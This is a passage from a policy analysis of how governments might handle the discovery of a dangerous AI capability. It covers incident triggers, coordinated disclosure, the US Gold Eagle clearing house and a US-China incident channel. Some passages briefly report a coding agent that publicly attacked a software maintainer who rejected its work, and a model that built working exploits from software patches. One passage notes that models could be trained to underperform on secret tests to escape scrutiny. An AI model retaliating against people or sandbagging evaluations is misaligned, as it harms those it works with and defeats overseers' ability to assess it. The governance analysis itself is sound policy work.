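Some people will also doubt the warning. Axios reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about doom, while another thought the company's warnings were credible. If defenders fix the worst flaws in time, there will be no wave of attacks, and doubts will grow because the emergency will look like a false alarm, as the 2009 influenza declaration did to its critics. Officials who have been through that may hesitate next time.

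Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to "weaken vetoes" because governments can no longer accept doing nothing. If they are right, a discovery that has harmed no one would not weaken vetoes, which is a particular problem for the Security Council's design. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September is a partial exception. No disaster forced them into it, but neither government gave up much.

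Publicity can spread the danger in two ways. Announcing that a model has an ability might encourage rivals to build a model that has it too, though they may do so anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, too soon for OpenAI to have started work in response to the announcement. Publishing technical details is clearly risky, because even a fix reveals the flaw it repairs. Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes that Anthropic gave it. From 21 Windows fixes, without the source code, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

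This is a strong argument against the duty to notify. The nuclear convention requires states to send details of the cause "promptly" to every state at risk, and when common software is affected, that means nearly every government. The WHO's design has a milder version of the problem, because the Director-General sends all states the evidence behind a declaration. A general warning to repair particular products quickly would reveal much less, although even a product's name helps attackers work out where to look.

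Most large airliners come from American and European manufacturers, but other countries could still protect themselves from the 737 MAX by closing their airspace. The grounding became effective worldwide because they copied the first authority's order. Copying an order against a dangerous AI model would protect countries much less, because a criminal abroad could still use a model barred from a country's market to attack its hospitals over the internet. Protection would depend on the two countries where AI development is concentrated. Only two governments would need to act, but if one restricted its own companies, the other might see a chance to get ahead and not issue an equivalent order.

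An airliner may not fly without a certificate, so a regulator can ground a type by suspending its approval and then wait for the manufacturer to show that the repair is sound. AI models have no such certificate, so a government that wants to stop one must find a legal power that fits. The American letter of June used export law, which covers foreigners' access, and Anthropic also shut out American customers only to be sure of complying. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, but a company could have refused that request. Without a certificate there is also no agreed standard for lifting the order. The FAA kept the 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months until it had approved a repair, while the restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted about three weeks.

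### Which verdicts survive

A single national order works best. It is the only design that could physically hold back the model by day 2, and the events of June suggest that it does not need a certificate or a treaty. It also works if the home government wants secrecy. But it depends entirely on that government's willingness to act, and it achieves almost nothing against a rival abroad or a model with public weights. The part of the design in which other countries copy the order fails, because foreign bans keep out the product without removing the threat.

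The design in which an executive declares an emergency works better than the organisation's lack of power would suggest. A declaration cannot stop a company, but by day 180 the only lasting protection is repaired software, and a trusted early warning does more than a ban to get software repaired. This assessment depends on two changes to the WHO's rules. The executive would need evidence from someone other than the home government, and would have to be able to withhold technical details from most of the people being warned. If the model's weights are public, the first change is unnecessary, and this design becomes the most useful of the six.

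The nuclear version of the duty to notify would work badly in this scenario because it applies too late and then requires sharing too much information with too many people. Aviation's rules on defects would fit better because they require the designer's country to warn others before anything has gone wrong.

The council ban is too slow for the first model in every version of the case. It might still come soon enough for later closed models if the council's experts had done most of their work before the discovery. The Security Council looks worse with each difference, because without victims there is less pressure on members not to use their vetoes, and the two governments with the most to lose both have one.

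The reversed default has the best timetable but is the least likely to be adopted. States accepted earlier reversed defaults because they expected to gain from them, but the United States and China already know that an automatic rule on dangerous models would mostly restrict their own companies. Either would want something substantial in exchange, which other governments have not yet offered.

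## Choices in building an AI emergency procedure

Every existing design would need changes to handle a dangerous AI discovery well. A procedure for AI would have to specify what triggers it, who receives the report, who decides, what they may order and when the order ends. Researchers have proposed answers to most of these questions, and the United States has been trying some of them domestically since June 2026.

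### What triggers the procedure

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They started from 27 candidates in AI law, incident databases and the rules of other fields, including health and finance. An assessor takes the criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
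2. Does the law exempt the field, as it often does for military uses?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these escalates the incident at once, without proof of harm.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and is it at least level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
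6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate" (countries must coordinate), "alert" (they should share information) or "discard". Gomez and colleagues walked ten cases through the criteria:

- Five escalated: Chinese-linked hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on several countries' infrastructure, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, fake news paid for by Russian military intelligence, and a Russian-linked network's seeding of AI training data with propaganda.
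- Two led to alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
- Three ended in a discard: an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed, Israeli military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

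The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, and were harder to apply to harm that builds up slowly. The deepfake and psychological harm cases qualified for escalation only because the assessors grouped many small cases, and the paper is inconsistent about how they qualified. It reports that the grouped harm passed the severity test, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any single category. Ten cases are too few to establish how often the criteria would fail, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

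Their criticism of current law is better supported, because anyone can check it against the texts. Nearly every trigger in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 requires proven harm. A developer who notices that someone has stolen a model's weights, for example, usually cannot see what the thieves do next. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn that by the time the harm is visible it may be too late to intervene. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the AI Act also defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models set up for some use, not for the underlying models.

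The eight criteria would not cover the discovery of a dangerous capability either. In the scenario where a company's unreleased model can break into common software, nobody has built a weapon, stolen the weights or lost control, so the third criterion does not apply. AI has not caused an incident, and a generous assessor might at most call the discovery a near miss and send an alert. Gomez and colleagues designed the immediate trigger for events that developers observe once a model is in use, and excluded what developers find in testing beforehand.

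A capability threshold would fill this gap. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards it will adopt when a model reaches them. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened protections for its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. European regulators applied the same burden of proof when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. But the companies write the thresholds and can change them. Eight of the 20 companies that promised such policies at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not published one by December 2025.

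The US government has set its own threshold. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models". A model can qualify before any harm or incident occurs, but the threshold applies only to hacking, and developers submit their models voluntarily.

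### Who receives the report

In cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities after interviewing 66 experts. It has three roles:

- Finders, such as developers, hired testers, independent researchers and government institutes, report that a model can do something dangerous.
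- A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, sorts the reports and passes on the serious ones.
- Defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and cloud providers, check the finding and prepare for it before the public hears of it.

Their worked example resembles the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which came two years later. In the example, a company finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. The coordinator informs the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which confirms the result and alerts the White House. The company tightens its security, and agencies then use the model to find and repair flaws. A hostile state develops a similar model a year later and achieves little with it.

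That year now looks optimistic, because a downloadable Chinese model followed Mythos Preview in less than five months. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that the plan works only while attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. They also thought companies might stay silent if they doubted that the law protected them, or might swamp the coordinator by reporting everything to avoid blame.

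In April 2026 no such coordinator existed, and Anthropic itself chose which organisations to warn. The June order then created a clearing house, Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. By its launch in July it was receiving reports of flaws from across industries, ranking them and coordinating checks, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

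Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, whereas the 2024 proposal was about what models can do. A developer that wants to report a capability goes to the agencies running the voluntary testing scheme. The order gives outside testers no similar way to report one.

Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts found the government's promises about the clearing house overblown, even for its narrower task, but thought it could help organisations decide what to repair first. It cannot compel anyone to install a fix (The Next Web, *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*). It also depends on companies trusting it enough to share what they find, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

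The order does not provide for warning other governments. Foreign users would still benefit, because a repair to a common product reaches customers everywhere, but their governments would not know how urgent the repair was. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the testing scheme prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

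A direct channel between the United States and China would connect the two governments that matter most. Karson and Koh designed one in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* in 2026, before the two countries agreed that September to create such a channel. They argue that the existing lines are unsuitable. The defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese and an American military aircraft collided in 2001.

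Their channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts. Civilian agencies would run it, because governments cut off military contacts first in a political dispute, and staff would use it regularly so that it worked when needed. They suggest the State Department for the American side, with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response. That definition would exclude a laboratory discovery, so the two governments would need a wider one.

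A UN office could reach every member state. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues suggest that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders and adopt them without a treaty. But they also find that UN bodies lack the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. Such an office would be better at passing on a warning than at judging whether it was true.

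### Who decides

A single official can decide fastest. In the American scheme, the NSA Director decides after consulting other officials, much as the WHO Director-General does for health emergencies. The argument for speed depends on the probability p that the danger is real, the harm H that acting in time would prevent, and the harm C that a false alarm would cause. Acting is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means p must exceed C/(C + H).

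Suppose a delay would cost a company $100 million and, if the warning is true, prevent attacks costing $10 billion. The official should then act on any warning with more than about a 1% chance of being true, even though some of these warnings will be almost 99% likely to be false. The figures are invented, but whenever the possible harm is much larger than the cost of acting, a sensible official will raise many false alarms. The dispute over the H1N1 influenza declaration shows how much even one apparent false alarm can damage trust.

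A small council might keep more of that trust. If five experts were each right 80% of the time and judged independently, the majority would be right 94% of the time. In practice they would all rely on the same test results from the same company, so the gain would be smaller. The council's main value would be political, since it is harder to accuse five people from different countries of serving one government's interests.

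Wilkinson and colleagues want the national AI safety institutes to have formal authority in a crisis and enough funding to exercise it. The institutes' staff would be natural members of such a council, but many institutes rely on companies' goodwill for access to models and might hesitate to rule against those companies.

A vote by all governments would carry the most legitimacy, but it would take too long during an emergency. Governments could instead vote in advance on the thresholds for action and the list of permitted measures, and leave one official or a council to apply them.

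In the United States, decisions made by the executive alone have drawn similar objections from critics on the right and the left. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary testing programme as an involuntary system of preapproval, citing the government's restrictions that month on Anthropic's Fable model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the programme voluntary "in name only".

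Section 3(c) of the order, however, rules out any mandatory licence. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article, explains how both could be true. The government helps to choose the partners who get early access, so taking part is a commercial advantage. The test is classified, so a company can learn whether its model is covered only by asking. The article also considers the possibility that the scheme might become irrelevant because nobody has to use it.

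### What the decider may order

The measures differ greatly in how many people must agree to them.

| Measure | Who must agree | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | The company, or one official who has its results | Unnecessary repair work | The warning may help attackers |
| Delay release | The company, or its home government | Lost sales and a weaker position against rivals | Other companies catch up |
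| Restrict access | The company, or a home government with a suitable legal power | Customers lose a service they rely on | No effect on weights already public |
| Pause training | Every leading developer, or in practice the American and Chinese governments | Months of lost progress | Outsiders cannot easily check |

Warning defenders requires so little agreement that a procedure could make it the default and let one official delay a warning for a few days if it would help attackers. KRDO, an American broadcaster, has reported that some companies already delay release so that partners can repair their systems. The June order lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. That is less than a quarter of the 129 days between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so the repairs would have to start during the 30 days.

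O'Brien and colleagues list several milder ways to restrict access. A company can limit how often customers use a model, remove a capability, bar particular uses or withdraw the model. Cloud providers can refuse to run it. These options matter because an official who can only choose between doing nothing and shutting a model down will tend to wait for more evidence.

One company can pause its own training, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, but it has little reason to pause for long while its rivals continue. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic cited this collective action problem when it went back on its promise to pause. A general pause would need government involvement and a way to check compliance, which makes it the least realistic emergency measure. It would be better to negotiate one separately, with more time.

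### Expiry, secrecy and compensation

An emergency order should lapse unless someone renews it, and a different body from the one that issued it should decide on the renewal. Otherwise the official who raised the alarm would also judge whether it had been justified. The renewal decision should come at least a week before the order expires, to avoid gaps like those between the WHO's Ebola recommendations. Wilkinson and colleagues add that emergency powers over AI need strict transparency rules and limits set by courts.

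The American scheme is weak on transparency. In early August the government reportedly finished its framework for testing models, but did not publish it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition from the left and right asked for its release in September. The large companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Small developers may therefore struggle to comply with rules that their largest competitors have already studied.

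Governments have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid scrutiny. But a government could publish the rest of the framework without revealing the questions, including who decides, how long a review takes, what a company may be asked to do and how it can object.

A company that loses sales over a false alarm has few remedies in the United States. The June order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A passage in thezvi's AI newsletter *The Once And Future Fable #5* predicts that the courts will eventually decide the dispute over Fable, partly on free speech grounds, but raises the question of who apart from the developers would have the right to sue.

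Public health offers a precedent for compensating businesses harmed by a mistaken emergency decision. In May 2011 officials in Hamburg wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for an outbreak of *E. coli* that killed about 50 people, and sales of vegetables collapsed. The European Union paid growers more than €200 million. Compensating AI developers could cost much more and would reward companies for building models close to the threshold. A fairer minimum would be to give the company prompt written reasons and a hearing within days, and to protect its secrets. Payment could be limited to cases where the official ignored evidence that the model was safe.

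### China's emergency planning

A procedure that covers only American models would leave out China, whose companies lead in downloadable models. China is not in the network of safety institutes, but it has done formal planning for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

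The guidelines follow the four phases of China's general emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Providers of public chatbots must also pass a security assessment and register their models before release. On paper, Chinese regulators can therefore block a model before it reaches the public, which American regulators cannot do.

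Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly cover content and ordinary security. The standard for the assessment, from April 2025, lists 31 risks, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices. A draft from February 2024 had mentioned self-replicating models, malware and biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks before a company can register a model, and that every frontier developer keep a safety policy with thresholds. None of the three Chinese companies that promised such policies in Seoul had published one by December 2025. One of the three was Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which later released GLM-5.3.

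Chinese regulators can move quickly once they see a problem. In March 2026, after the open-source agent OpenClaw had spread through technology companies and local governments, they moved to restrict its use at state-owned firms and government agencies because of data security concerns. But this restricted users of software that was already public. Zhang and colleagues describe no duty to warn other countries, so foreign governments would learn of a dangerous discovery in China only if Beijing chose to tell them.

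### Agreeing beforehand

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that states should draft emergency agreements now and keep them ready. Their model is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had a draft on cutting a group of refrigerant gases years before other governments were ready to accept one. They set three conditions for a ready-made agreement on AI:

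- States settle its scope and main duties in advance.
- It comes in parts, so that governments can use only those that suit the crisis.
- Existing bodies can enforce it, with no need to create new ones first.

The procedure would include "red lines", risks that states have agreed in advance not to accept. Crossing one would trigger a predetermined response, such as reporting a threat. Each government would also have domestic emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions. These would include the power to demand data and impose temporary restrictions.

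The nuclear conventions of 1986 support drafting in advance, because experts finished them in four weeks partly by building on older drafts. Drafting in advance also keeps arguments over wording separate from arguments over blame. But an unsigned draft binds no one, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that its use would still depend on political will at the time. They call the approach "second-best" to agreeing on rules before a crisis. A draft may also be written for the wrong danger. For example, one about biological weapons might be of little use against a model that breaks encryption.

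### A few states or all of them

Some proposals would start with a small group, but they disagree about which one. Karson and Koh would begin with the United States and China, because those two lead in frontier AI and fewer parties means fewer competing political agendas. Wilkinson and colleagues would start with rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI institutes, building on groups that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes, the EU or the G7. Allies trust one another enough to exchange test results, but their group would exclude China and could do nothing about a Chinese model. The United States and China are the two main sources of danger, but they lack the trust needed to share much more than a warning. A procedure could reasonably use both groups, with allies checking the facts and the United States passing the conclusion to China.

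The American case against a global body rests partly on this practical advantage. Its supporters argue that the country where a model was built has the facts, the legal power and the experts, and that a world body would add delay but none of these. They also see harm in slowing down. The June order credits America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. On this view, a government that let others restrict its models would weaken its own defences, possibly at the request of rivals.

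Supporters of universal procedures reply that the countries left out would suffer the attacks too. A hospital in Kenya may run the same software as one in Ohio, and Kenya's government has less money for repairs. Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that middle powers such as India, Singapore and Switzerland control parts of the supply chain and can offer neutral places to negotiate, so a small group that leaves them out may need them later.

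The disagreement is narrower for some measures than for others. An order to a company requires only its home government, and a vote by 190 others would delay it. A warning can go to every country with little loss if it leaves out the technical details. A few states could therefore decide and act first while agreeing to warn the rest within a fixed time. Karson and Koh would let more countries join their channel later, but the original members would have little reason to hurry, as the slow enlargements of ICAO's Council showed. Other countries would be safer if the first agreement set a date for them to join.
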